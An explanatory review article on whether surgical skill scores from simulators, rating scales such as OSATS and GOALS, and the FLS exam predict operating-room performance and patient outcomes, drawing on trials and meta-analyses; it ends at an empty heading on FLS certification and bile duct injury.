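# Do Surgical Skill Scores Predict Patient Outcomes? Evidence from Simulators and Rated Operative Video

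## What does it mean for a surgical skill score to predict patient outcomes?

A surgical skill score is a measure of how well a surgeon operates. It can come from a machine that times and tracks a practice task, or from people who watch the surgeon operate and fill in a rating scale. Teaching hospitals use such scores to give trainees feedback, and some certifying bodies use them to decide who passes. Researchers have also asked whether the scores predict outcomes, meaning whether the patients of high scorers have fewer complications, need fewer repeat operations and die less often than the patients of low scorers.

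For a long time, the senior surgeon in the room judged a trainee's skill. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) described this judgement as subjective and unreliable, since even experienced surgeons disagree considerably when they rate the same trainee. British trainees' logbooks were no better, because they recorded how many operations a trainee had done but not how well. Meanwhile, shorter working hours and changes to training had nearly halved the number of operations a trainee saw, so hospitals were less willing to rely on repetition alone to produce competence.

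Surgical skill can be studied at three levels: the score on a simulator, the surgeon's performance in a real operation, and the patient's result. Simulation researchers label these T1, T2 and T3. *Conducting multicenter research in healthcare simulation* defines T1 as results in the simulation laboratory, T2 as better care of patients, and T3 as better health. Evidence of success at one level does not establish success at the next. A trainee may move rings between pegs quickly and still cut into the wrong layer of tissue when a real gallbladder is inflamed and bleeding. Several frail patients may die even though their surgeon operated very well.

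Studies test different steps between simulator performance and patient results. Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*, searched for studies that related direct ratings of real operations to patients' results. They found seven published up to August 2021, all of which used recorded video. These studies tested the link between operating performance and patient results, and none involved a simulator.

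### Keyhole surgery, robotic surgery and their simulators

Most of this research concerns keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery and the robotic surgery that developed from it. Both use a camera inside the body, so the operation is easy to record. In keyhole surgery of the abdomen, the camera and fine instruments go in through three or more ports, each about 10 mm across. Patients have less pain and go home sooner than after open surgery, but the operation is harder for the surgeon. According to Malik, Naeem and colleagues in *Validation and reliability of Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills*, this is because the surgeon cannot touch the tissue, has no three-dimensional view, loses the dexterity of the fingers, and must get used to instruments that pivot where they enter the body, so that the tip goes left when the hand goes right.

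In robotic surgery, the surgeon steers the instruments from a console. The robot filters out hand tremor, scales large hand movements down to small ones and gives a stereoscopic view. According to figures from the manufacturer Intuitive Surgical, the share of prostate removals done with robots rose from 17% to 83% in six years. Carpenter and Sundaram (2017) cite these figures in *Training the next generation of surgeons in robotic surgery* and complain that standard training lagged far behind.

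Simulators for both use box trainers, virtual reality or animal tissue. A box trainer is a box with a camera and real instruments, in which the trainee practises simple tasks such as placing hoops on pegs. A virtual reality simulator replaces the contents of the box with computer graphics. Early models showed only abstract shapes, while later ones include whole procedures such as gallbladder removal. The computer records time, path length and instrument errors, so no human rater has to watch. Animal tissue, either a live anaesthetised pig or organs from a dead one, comes closest to a real operation but is expensive and labour-intensive. Virtual reality is also expensive. Carpenter and Sundaram put the main robotic simulators at roughly $85,000 to $125,000 each, before service contracts.

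### How a rating scale works

The oldest of the common scales is OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills, which a group in Toronto developed in the 1990s as an examination. Trainees moved between timed stations, doing tasks such as joining two ends of bowel on a model, while examiners marked them on a checklist for the task and on a global rating scale that applied to any task. The global scale has seven items, each scored from 1 to 5. On "respect for tissue", for example, a trainee scores 1 for often using unnecessary force or damaging tissue by using an instrument wrongly, 3 for careful handling with occasional accidental damage, and 5 for consistently appropriate handling with minimal damage. Raters use 2 and 4, which have no descriptions, for cases in between.

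The global scale stayed in use longer than the checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), twenty trainees took the examination twice, once on bench models and once on live animals. The global ratings, unlike the checklists, separated junior from senior trainees in both formats.

The scale's wording is general enough that surgeons could also use it in the operating room. *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale* (Niitsu, Hirabayashi and colleagues, 2012) describes its use at a hospital in Hiroshima, where supervisors scored ten trainees after real operations. Scores rose with each year of training, but the supervisors knew which year each trainee was in, which may have exaggerated the differences. Peer rating, in which other surgeons score a video without knowing who is operating,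 removes this problem.

GOALS, the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills, adapts the idea to keyhole surgery, and GEARS, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills, adapts GOALS to robotic surgery. GEARS had six domains in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills* (Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2012). A later version leaves out autonomy, the trainee's ability to finish without prompting, which is hard to judge from video. Studies that report GEARS out of 25 use this shorter version.

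| Scale | Made for | What the rater scores, 1 to 5 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSATS | Open surgery, first on models and animals | Respect for tissue; time and motion; instrument handling; knowledge of instruments; use of assistants; flow and planning; knowledge of the procedure | 7 to 35 |
| GOALS | Keyhole surgery | Depth perception; use of both hands; efficiency; tissue handling; autonomy | 5 to 25 |
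| GEARS, five domains | Robotic surgery | Depth perception; use of both hands; efficiency; force sensitivity; control of the robot | 5 to 25 |

Scales with the same name can differ. Several of the video studies use a modified OSATS that drops the items on knowledge and assistants. One such version, reproduced in *Performance with robotic surgery versus 3D- and 2D-laparoscopy*, adds an item for tissue exposure and an overall score, and labels the grades from "deficient" at 1 through "average" at 3 to "master" at 5. A 4 on that scale therefore doesn't mean the same as a 4 on the Toronto scale.

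### Extrapolation

Many medical educators now decide what a score is good for using a framework from the psychometrician Michael Kane, set out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane treats the use of a test as an argument with four inferences, any of which can fail. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains these inferences using lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid. In this example, new doctors practise on a model and a rater scores them.

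Scoring is the inference from what the doctor did to the number on the form. Generalisation is the inference from that number to how the doctor would score across other raters, attempts and models. Extrapolation is the inference that a doctor who scores well on the model also does the procedure well on patients. The last inference, which Kane calls implications or decision, is from all this to an action, such as letting the doctor attempt the procedure.

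Cook and Hatala reviewed the published evidence for one lumbar puncture checklist. They found reasonable support for scoring and generalisation but a gap at extrapolation, because nobody had compared the same doctors' scores on the model and on patients. They still thought the checklist good enough to decide who may try a first puncture under supervision, but not to certify a neurologist for independent practice. On this view, validity belongs to a particular use of a score, so it makes little sense to call a test "validated" without saying for what use.

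Studies often lack evidence for extrapolation, partly because a weaker kind of evidence is so easy to get. Researchers give the test to beginners and experts, and the experts score higher. In Cook and Hatala's review of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment, 306 made this comparison, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared the score with a separate measure. Malik and colleagues' study of GOALS in Lahore is typical. Junior trainees averaged 7.6 points and consultants 22.8, and Malik and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. But consultants would outscore juniors on almost any test with surgical content. Cook and Hatala give the hypothetical example of a suturing test that actually measures only sterile technique, on which senior doctors would still score higher.

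### Process, product and patient result

A criterion is the real-world result that a test score is supposed to predict. Studies of surgical skill use three kinds of criteria, and mistaking one for another causes a good deal of confusion.

A process criterion describes the operation itself, such as how long it took, how many errors the surgeon made, or what rating the surgeon earned. Operating time is the easiest to collect but among the hardest to interpret. Niitsu and colleagues note that time and blood loss vary with the patient, and Moorthy and colleagues call time an unreliable measure in real procedures for similar reasons.

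A criterion of product describes what the surgeon leaves behind or takes out. After a cancer operation, a pathologist can check whether the removed specimen is intact and whether tumour reaches the cut edge. On a bench model, researchers have measured how much a sewn blood vessel leaks and how firmly a knot holds. Moorthy and colleagues explain that such measures are appealing because some harm from poor technique, such as a cancer that returns, may take years to show.

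A patient outcome is a complication, a reoperation, a readmission or a death. These outcomes matter most to patients and depend least on the surgeon's technical skill alone.

### The statistics

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect rising straight line. Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 between a skill score and a complication rate would account for a quarter of the variation in that rate. A simulator score that correlates with operating performance need not correlate with patient results, even if performance does. If simulator scores correlate 0.5 with performance, and performance correlates 0.5 with good patient results, the correlation between the scores and those results could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25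 (0.5 × 0.5) if the scores were related to patient results only through performance.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 10 of 100 patients of low-scoring surgeons have a complication, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. If 5 of 100 patients of high-scoring surgeons do, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.47. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 here means lower odds of a complication for the high scorers' patients.

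A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Woods and colleagues pooled three studies and found an odds ratio for reoperation of 0.44, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.83, so the true difference could be very large or modest. If the interval included 1, the data would also be consistent with no difference. For bleeding, the same review gives an odds ratio of 0.66 with an interval of 0.65 to 0.68, from only two studies. The review's pooling method bases the interval's width on how much the studies disagree, so two studies that happen to have nearly the same result produce an interval too narrow to believe.

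Many of these odds ratios compare the quarter of surgeons with the highest scores to the quarter with the lowest. In a study of 20 surgeons, each group has five people, however many thousands of patients they treated. These groups also give the widest contrast available, so the odds ratio is of little use for comparing two surgeons with scores near the middle.

Risk adjustment corrects statistically for how ill the patients were and how difficult their operations were. A model estimates each patient's chance of a complication from facts such as age, other diseases and type of operation. If it predicts 16 complications among a surgeon's 200 patients and 20 occur, the surgeon had 25% more complications than expected. The model can correct only for recorded facts, so a surgeon who takes cases others refuse may look worse than they are.

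Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not chance, from 0 to 1. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* shows that it can vary widely by task. Differences between surgeons made up 47% of the variation in scores for closing an incision in the heart's upper chamber, 27% for stitches in the mitral valve, and 4% for freeing an artery in the chest. Differences in how strict the raters were made up 21%, 34% and 33%, respectively, so the rater affected the score on the artery task far more than the surgeon did. Using more raters and more attempts raises reliability, which reached 0.82 for the heart closure with two of each.

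Most papers report agreement between raters, which is one part of reliability. For GEARS, Goh and colleagues found agreement of 0.80 in prostate operations, but their raters included the attending surgeon and the person operating, and none were blinded. On videos of rectal surgery, *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* reports an average of 0.49, and a similar study of robotic kidney surgery found 0.44. Papers calculate agreement in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Reliability also looks high when a study includes both first-year trainees and consultants, because their scores spread widely. The same scale will usually do worse among practising surgeons, who are more alike.

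### A training effect is not a forecast

Writers on simulation often conflate the claim that simulator training improves surgery with the claim that a person's score predicts that person's results.

A randomised trial can test the claim about training. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 such trials in gallbladder removal. Each randomly assigned junior trainees or medical students to virtual reality practice or to a comparison group, which had either no extra training or another kind of simulator. Assessors then scored them as they removed a gallbladder from a pig or a patient, mainly using OSATS, GOALS, time and errors. These trials compare group averages, so they can show that training works without showing that simulator scores predict who will operate best. For example, practice could improve every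 trainee's performance by the same five points even if simulator scores did not predict which trainee would operate best. These measures also do not capture patient outcomes. The 2026 review *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* finds that evidence on those outcomes is still limited, with small samples, single sites and short follow-up.

Testing the claim about forecasting requires a different design, in which researchers score each person and compare the scores with what happens later. Psychologists call this kind of evidence predictive validity. In *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, De Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov used this design to test whether passing an eight-station OSATS predicted later performance among 133 first-year trainees in Toronto who sat the exam between 2002 and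 2012. A score could forecast well without any training effect if it measured a steadiness of hand that practice does not change.

Training that improves patient outcomes can also make skill scores less useful for predicting them. Many programmes have trainees practise until they reach a set score. Their final scores then vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, so a programme may benefit patients even though its scores hardly distinguish one graduate from another.

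## Does training on a simulator make surgeons better in the operating room?

Surgeons who choose to practise on a simulator probably differ from those who do not. They may be keener, have lighter rotas or already be good with their hands, so if they later operate better, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the practice. Random assignment removes this confounding by evening out talent, keenness and experience between the groups on average. Groups of eight trainees may still be poorly matched, so some research teams have tested the trainees' ability, or watched them operate, before the training began.

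Most of these teams counted errors or rated skill on video. Only a few counted complications.

### Errors and ratings in gallbladder removal

*Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) describes the first randomised, blinded test of whether virtual reality practice carries over to a real operation. The researchers tested 16 surgical residents at Yale for spatial and hand-eye ability, then randomly assigned eight of them to practise on MIST VR, a desktop simulator. The trainee uses two instrument handles to position a virtual ball inside a box and touch it with a virtual burning hook. Four experienced surgeons did the task ten times each to set a standard. The eight residents practised for about an hour at a time until they matched that standard on two consecutive attempts, which took them three to eight sessions.

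All 16 residents then removed a gallbladder, each with a senior surgeon who did not know whether the resident had trained. Two surgeons who did not know who was operating watched video of the resident separating the gallbladder from the liver. For each minute, they marked whether any of eight errors had occurred. The trained residents averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the others 7.38. Untrained residents injured the gallbladder five times and burned the wrong tissue five times, while trained residents did each once. A senior surgeon took over the instruments six times, always from an untrained resident.

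Because the raters marked errors minute by minute, residents who operated more slowly had more chances to make one. The trained residents were 29% faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. The extra time alone would give the untrained residents only about 40% more errors, but they made six times as many as the trained residents. What the errors meant for patients is less clear, because a minute without progress counted as much as a burn, and Seymour and colleagues did not link any of the errors to harm.

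Grantcharov, Kristiansen and colleagues (2004), in *Randomized clinical trial of virtual reality simulation for laparoscopic skills training*, used the same simulator but had each of 16 trainees remove a gallbladder before random assignment and another afterwards, so they could measure how much each person improved. The trained group did all six simulator tasks ten times, with no standard to reach. They were faster than the untrained group in the second operation (P = 0.021, meaning that if training made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time). They also improved more in errors and in economy of movement (P = 0.003 for each). Humm and colleagues list 20 trainees as enrolled and 16 as analysed, so the comparison leaves out a fifth of those enrolled.

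A single operation cannot show whether the advantage lasts. Ahlberg, Enochsson and colleagues (2007), in *Proficiency-based virtual reality training significantly reduces the error rate for residents*, followed 13 Swedish residents through their first ten gallbladder removals. Residents who had first trained to an expert standard averaged 28.4 errors (confidence interval 23.5 to 33.3), while the others averaged 86.2 (58.2 to 114.1). The untrained group also took 58% longer, but Thomas (2013), in *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, notes that the difference in time was not statistically significant. The assessors scored 37 of as many as 130 operations.

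The untrained residents' errors also varied far more from person to person than the trained residents' errors did, as they had at Yale. Practicing to a fixed standard seems to help partly by preventing the worst first operations.

Trainees without a simulator may catch up quickly. *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (Spiliotis, Spiliotis and Palios, 2020) reviewed 18 randomised trials that all ended in a real operating room. In one, by Palter and colleagues, 20 residents each removed five gallbladders. Those who had followed a simulation-based curriculum scored higher on the first four but not on the fifth.

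Spiliotis and colleagues also include two trials of camera navigation, the job of holding and steering the camera for the operating surgeon. Neither found a significant advantage for simulator training in the operating room. In one of them, with 36 novices, those who had practised on a simulator did better than the control group on a simulated test but no better when they steered the camera during a gallbladder removal.

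Humm and colleagues pooled the gallbladder trials. Compared with no additional training, virtual reality practice raised OSATS scores by 6.22 points (95% confidence interval 3.81 to 8.36) and shortened the operation by 8.35 minutes (3.60 to 13.10). GOALS scores rose by only 0.91 points (−0.29 to 2.11).

The OSATS figure comes from three trials with 97 trainees. Two tested the trainees on pig organs. The third tested them on patients, but those trainees also had case-based teaching, box-trainer practice and time in the operating room, so their improvement cannot be attributed to virtual reality alone. The GOALS figure comes from three other comparisons, all on pigs or pig organs. Eleven of the review's 18 trials tested trainees this way, so they measured performance in the laboratory, not in the operating room.

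Nevertheless, five of the six patient trials that compared virtual reality with no additional training favoured virtual reality. The exception had 13 first-year residents who practised only basic tasks. Among the pig trials, one in Norway found the opposite. Untrained students and interns scored higher on depth perception, use of both hands and efficiency than those trained on a simulator that feeds force back to the hands.

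Humm and colleagues found no significant difference between virtual reality and other kinds of simulator, but their comparison had 56 trainees and does not show that the simulators are equally good. The pooled GOALS score, on a scale that spans 20 points, was 5.23 points lower after virtual reality, with an interval from 11.64 points lower to 1.18 higher. Box trainers could therefore be much better or about the same.

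### From the video score to the patient

In *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery* (2009), Danish gynaecologists Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues tested a longer stretch of surgery, salpingectomy, which is the removal of a fallopian tube. They enrolled 24 trainees with no experience of advanced keyhole surgery from seven hospital departments. Their simulator could reproduce the whole operation, and trainees in the simulator group repeated it until they reached an expert standard twice in a row, which took a median of 28 simulated operations and about seven hours.

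Each trainee then did a first real salpingectomy, with a supervisor who could give spoken instructions but not touch the instruments. Two blinded observers scored the video on ten items, for a total between 10 and 50. The simulator group had a median score of 33 and a median operating time of 12 minutes, compared with 23 points and 24 minutes in the control group. In an earlier study with the same scale, the median score was 24 for surgeons with fewer than five operations, 33 for those with 20 to 50 and 39 for experts. After seven hours on the simulator, the trainees' median score therefore matched that of surgeons who had done 20 to 50 operations.

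The trial's conditions favoured the simulator. Larsen and colleagues excluded patients with a body mass index above 27, previous lower abdominal surgery or severe disease, so the operations were simple. The trainees had also practised the same operation that observers judged them on, and the researchers did not test how far the skill would carry over to other operations.

Larsen and colleagues did not set out to compare complications, and they argue that complication rates are the wrong way to judge training. If supervision works, the supervisor steps in before harm is done, so good and bad trainees should both have complication rates similar to the supervisor's. Larsen and colleagues also think that a trial large enough to detect a difference would need far more trainees than exist.

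A trial at the Mayo Clinic two years later found a difference anyway. In *Simulation-based mastery learning improves patient outcomes in laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, Zendejas, Cook and colleagues (2011) had 50 residents each do one keyhole repair of a groin hernia, then randomly assigned them to standard training or to mastery learning, in which trainees practise until they reach a fixed standard. The standard was a two-minute repair on the simulator, the average time of five experienced instructors. Fifth-year residents needed about eight attempts to reach it and first-year residents about 26, according to *Simulator Tops Standard Training for Laparoscopic Hernia Repair*, The Hospitalist's report from the meeting where Zendejas presented the trial.

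The residents did 219 repairs on 146 patients. After training, the mastery group took 34 minutes per repair and the other group took 48, adjusted for how much of the operation the resident did. On a version of GOALS that runs from 6 to 30, the mastery group averaged 21.9 and the other group 18.3. Complications during surgery, such as tearing the lining of the abdomen, occurred in 7% of the mastery group's procedures and 29% of the other group's. Complications after surgery, such as fluid collections or difficulty passing urine, followed 9% of the mastery group's procedures and 26% of the other group's. Patients stayed overnight after 7% and 21% of procedures, respectively.

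These are patient outcomes, but the complications that Zendejas and colleagues name don't include death or reoperation. The size of the effect is uncertain. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.28 for complications after surgery. Zendejas and colleagues report 0.04 after adjusting for the supervising surgeon, the difficulty of the repair and the patient's other diseases, among other factors. For overnight stays, the raw odds ratio is also about 0.28, but the adjusted one is 0, which would mean that no mastery patient stayed overnight. Models that adjust for many factors using few events often produce such extreme numbers, and 7% of one group's repairs is about eight at most. The raw percentages are the better guide, and they still show a large difference.

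### The SIMULATE trial

The largest trial that included complications among its outcomes was in urology. Aydın, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes*, recruited 94 residents in ten countries who had done at most ten ureterorenoscopies, in which the surgeon passes a thin telescope through the bladder and up towards the kidney, often to remove stones. As in the earlier trials, one group took a simulation course and the other learned in the operating room as usual. The course lasted two to three days and included virtual reality, bench models and, where available, human cadavers. It also taught non-technical skills, such as communication and decision making, in a mock operating room.

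Aydın and colleagues followed each resident for 25 procedures or 18 months. Their primary endpoint was the number of procedures a resident needed to become proficient, defined as scoring at least 28 on OSATS in three consecutive operations. In the simulation group, 21 residents became proficient after a median of eight procedures, compared with 18 residents after a median of nine in the conventional group.

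The hazard ratio was 1.41, meaning that simulation-trained residents became proficient at 1.41 times the rate of the others. Its confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 2.75, so the result on the trial's primary endpoint was inconclusive, consistent with anything from a 28% slower rate to one nearly three times as fast. Aydın and colleagues also report that the simulation group needed fewer procedures to master the harder, flexible form of the operation, but that result is just as inconclusive (confidence interval 0.39 to 2.02).

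Simulation training looked better on the secondary endpoints. Simulation-trained residents scored an average of 1.42 points higher on OSATS (0.91 to 1.92). Their patients had 15 complications, compared with 37 in the conventional group, and 3 ureter injuries, compared with 9. If each group did about half of the trial's 1,140 operations, the complication rates were roughly 2.6% and 6.5%.

The P value for total complications was 0.003, which would remain below 0.05 after correction for 16 tests. Such a correction matters because researchers who test many secondary endpoints will sometimes find a difference by chance. With five independent tests of treatments that do nothing, the probability of at least one P value below 0.05 is about 23%. ISRCTN's *Simulation in urological training and education* (2016), the trial's entry in a public registry, listed complications as a secondary outcome from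 the start. In October 2019, twelve days before the trial's end date, Aydın's team dropped a second rating scale from the primary endpoint and replaced costs with a count of stone-free patients, but they kept complications during and after surgery as an outcome.

Dropout is more worrying. Only 65 of the 94 residents contributed operations, a loss of 31%. Randomisation balanced the original groups, but it does not guarantee that the remaining residents were comparable. If struggling residents tended to leave the simulation group but stay in the conventional group, the simulation group would have fewer complications even if the course had taught nothing. With this much dropout, a modest imbalance of this kind could produce a good part of the gap.

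The P values also depend on how the operations are counted. A simple exact test on 15 against 37, assuming equal numbers of operations, gives a value close to the reported 0.003, which suggests that Aydın and colleagues treated every operation as independent. But the same 65 residents did all 1,140 operations, and one resident or hospital could account for several complications, so the true uncertainty is larger. For ureteric injuries, the same test on 3 against 9 gives a P value of about 0.15. The reported value is below 0.001, so it must come from another method or from very unequal numbers of operations.

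Measurement may also have favoured the course. According to the ISRCTN entry, the residents' own supervisors gave the OSATS scores, and the researchers took complications up to 48 hours after surgery from patients' notes. The entry does not mention blinding the supervisors. Someone who knows a resident has taken the course may score generously or be less likely to record a minor problem.

The two secondary results also differ greatly in size. A gain of 1.42 points on a scale from 7 to 35 is small, while a 60% drop in complications is very large. The course may have prevented complications by teaching judgement and communication, which OSATS hardly measures, or the drop may be partly an artefact. If the first explanation is right, the rating scale missed most of what mattered to patients, which weakens the case for using it to predict outcomes.

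### Pooled effects on patients

*Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (Cook and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 609 studies comparing simulation training with no training. The 35,226 trainees were doctors, nurses, dentists and other healthcare staff. Effects were measured in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 moves the average trainee to about the 84th percentile of the untrained group. The pooled effect was 1.09 for the process of performing a skill in a test setting, 0.81 for behaviour with real patients, other than speed, and 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) for direct effects on patients. The benefit was therefore smallest for patients themselves, but still moderate.

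Most of this evidence is weaker than that from the surgical trials. Only 137 of the 609 studies were randomised, while 405 tested a single group before and after training, so their results could include gains from anything else the trainees learned in the meantime. Only 32 studies measured effects on patients, and results differed widely between studies in all the main analyses.

The effect of simulator training also depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Accreditation and certification requirements for hernia centers and surgeons*, a guideline for hernia surgery, summarises an earlier review of 219 studies of simulation for keyhole surgery. The review found large benefits compared with no training, but only a moderate advantage over other forms of teaching.

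Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, compared simulation training that requires trainees to reach a set standard, as mastery learning does, with simulation training that has no such requirement. The competency-based training had a large advantage for skill, but only a small one for behaviour in practice and for patient outcomes. Few studies had measured behaviour in practice or patient outcomes.

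Cook and colleagues found a moderate effect on patients in 2011 when they compared simulation training with no intervention. The effect that Vermylen and colleagues found in 2025 was small, but it is consistent with the earlier result because they estimated the effect of adding a required standard to simulation training. The distinction matters because many programmes already own simulators and have to decide whether to make trainees reach a standard on them. In *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes*, a review of 19 papers, six studies trained people to a predetermined level, while ten had them practise for a set amount of time.

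### Individual scores inside the trials

If a randomised trial shows that practice on a simulator improves real operations, simulated and real operations must draw on some of the same skill. That gives some support for extrapolating from the simulator to the operating room.

Individual results still varied in the Danish trial. All 11 trainees in the simulator group whom Larsen and colleagues analysed had reached the same expert standard on the simulator twice in a row, but their scores in the real operation ranged from 25 to 39. Two scored below 30, the level that Larsen and colleagues had set as acceptable. Passing the simulator test cannot explain these differences, because all 11 had passed it.

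A finer measure, such as the number of attempts each person needed (16 to 39), might have predicted operating scores better. But with 11 people, even a correlation of 0.5 between attempts and operating scores would have a confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.85, which is consistent with both no relation and a very strong one. Trials of this size can detect a ten-point difference between groups but are far too small to show whether a trainee's score predicts that trainee's results.

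## Do simulator scores and certification exams predict later results?

The largest review of studies that assessed people both on a simulator and at work covers the literature up to February 2013. It included 33 of the 11,628 articles screened, with 1,203 participants in all, or about 36 per study. Most of the studies included doctors in training, and some included practising doctors, medical students, dentists or nurses.

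The reviewers pooled the correlations separately for three kinds of measurement at work:

| Measured at work | Studies | Pooled correlation with simulator score | 95% confidence interval | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' behaviour with patients, such as a rating of technique | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 26% |
| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 | 19% |
| Patient outcomes | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 | 6% |

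If simulator scores and later results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67% of the people in the top half on the simulator are also in the top half for behaviour with patients. A correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of them are in the top half for patient outcomes, compared with 50% by chance. The five studies of patient outcomes are also consistent with no relation, and with one almost as strong as the relation with behaviour.

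A simulator score and a rating at work measure much the same thing, often on similar scales. A patient's recovery depends on much more than the clinician's skill, and chance further weakens its correlation with simulator scores. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the score's reliability and the outcome's reliability. For example, if skill on the simulator truly correlated 0.6 with a clinician's long-run results, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for the score and 0.2 for the outcome rate, the expected correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24. The pooled figure could therefore come from a strong relation measured unreliably, but it could equally come from a weak one measured well.

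The reviewers concluded that simulator tests with good evidence behind them might replace workplace ratings for some procedures. The correlation of 0.51 gives that some support, but it compares two kinds of performance score, not scores with patient outcomes. Only one of the 33 studies reported evidence on the consequences of using the test.

### The FLS exam

Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) is a US certification with a knowledge test and five timed tasks in a box trainer. The tasks come from MISTELS, a training and testing programme that surgeons at McGill University in Montreal developed in the 1990s. In *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2004), Fried, Feldman and colleagues describe how five experienced surgeons watched videotapes of four keyhole operations and listed what made them different from open surgery. The McGill group turned these differences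 into exercises. It later dropped two, fixing a mesh and clipping a tube, because they cost a lot in supplies and added little to the assessment.

In the first of the remaining tasks, the candidate lifts six rings off a pegboard one at a time, passes each from one instrument to the other in mid-air, places it on a second board, and then moves them all back. Next, the candidate cuts a circle out of a piece of gauze along a marked line. In the task after that, the candidate tightens a ready-made loop around a foam tube at a marked point. In each of the last two tasks, the candidate stitches a slit in a rubber drain closed, first tying the knot inside the box and then, in the other task, tying it outside and pushing it down.

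An examiner subtracts the candidate's time from a cut-off time, then subtracts penalties for errors such as dropping a ring out of view, straying from the line while cutting or tying a knot that slips. The result is divided by a target score, which the McGill group took from excellent senior trainees, so that 100 means excellent on all five tasks. Together, the tasks take about 45 minutes.

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons made MISTELS the practical part of FLS in 2004. General surgeons seeking certification from the American Board of Surgery must now take FLS before the board's qualifying exam, according to the *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery* page of the American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG). ABOG has also required its own candidates to pass either FLS or a rival programme since the 2019–2020 academic year.

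### FLS scores and rated operations

Fried and colleagues tested 19 people on the simulator. Within two weeks, two trained observers who did not know the simulator scores rated each person separating a gallbladder from the liver. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.81, so the scores accounted for about 66% of the variation in the ratings. With 19 people, the confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.92.

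When Fried presented the work, another surgeon asked what explained the remaining third. Fried thought it was probably the patient's disease and the trainee's recognition of the anatomy, knowledge of the procedure, and confidence in a real operating room, none of which the box measures. Lawrence Way, a surgeon from San Francisco, thought it was too early to make big predictions about a surgeon's ability from such limited observations.

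A larger McGill study compared FLS scores with GOALS ratings from the operating room for 40 people, each tested on both within six months, and found a correlation of 0.77. An FLS cut-off of 70 identified those who operated at the level of experienced surgeons with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%. The researchers chose that cut-off because it worked best in these 40 people, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate in a new group.

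The 40 people ranged from first-year trainees to attending surgeons, and that range accounts for some of the correlation. *FLS Simulator Training to Proficiency Improves Laparoscopic Performance in the Operating Room* (Sroka, 2009), a McGill thesis, gives average GOALS scores of 12 for first- and second-year trainees, 17 for third- and fourth-year trainees, and 22 for more senior surgeons. FLS scores still predicted GOALS scores after the researchers adjusted for experience, but people at the same stage of training can differ a good deal in how much they have operated.

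Two studies by surgeons at the University of Manitoba got opposite results for FLS. *Does laparoscopic simulation predict intraoperative performance?* (Steigerwald, Park and colleagues, 2014) found strong evidence that FLS tasks predicted how 26 participants would perform when removing a gallbladder from a patient, but incomplete evidence for a virtual reality simulator called LapVR. *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate* (Steigerwald, Park and colleagues, 2015) tested 14 first-year residents with almost no experience of keyhole surgery, who each removed a gallbladder from a live pig with no senior surgeon taking over. Their FLS scores explained none of the variation in their GOALS scores (P = 0.98).

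Steigerwald and colleagues think that beginners are too alike for the test to tell them apart, which is plausible but fits their numbers badly. The residents averaged 21.5 on GOALS, about what McGill's most experienced surgeons scored, with a standard deviation of 6.7, more than twice that of McGill's junior trainees. On a scale that stops at 25, that spread would require most of the residents to score near the top and a few near the bottom. The figures may come from a different scale or contain an error. In any case, with a sample of 14, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the study does not rule out that FLS scores predict something among beginners.

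Sroka's thesis also includes a randomised trial of training on the FLS tasks. Seventeen junior residents with low GOALS scores either practised until they reached a fixed standard or continued their usual training, and 16 finished. Practice averaged seven and a half hours, a third of it supervised. The trained group's GOALS scores rose from 11.3 to 17.4 and the control group's from 12.0 to 13.8. The raters did not know which group each resident was in. By McGill's averages, the trained residents improved by about as much as residents do in two years of ordinary training.

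Sroka's raters, like Fried's, watched only the separation of the gallbladder from the liver. The most feared complication of the operation usually starts earlier, when the surgeon has to identify the duct that drains the gallbladder before cutting it.

### FLS certification and bile duct injury

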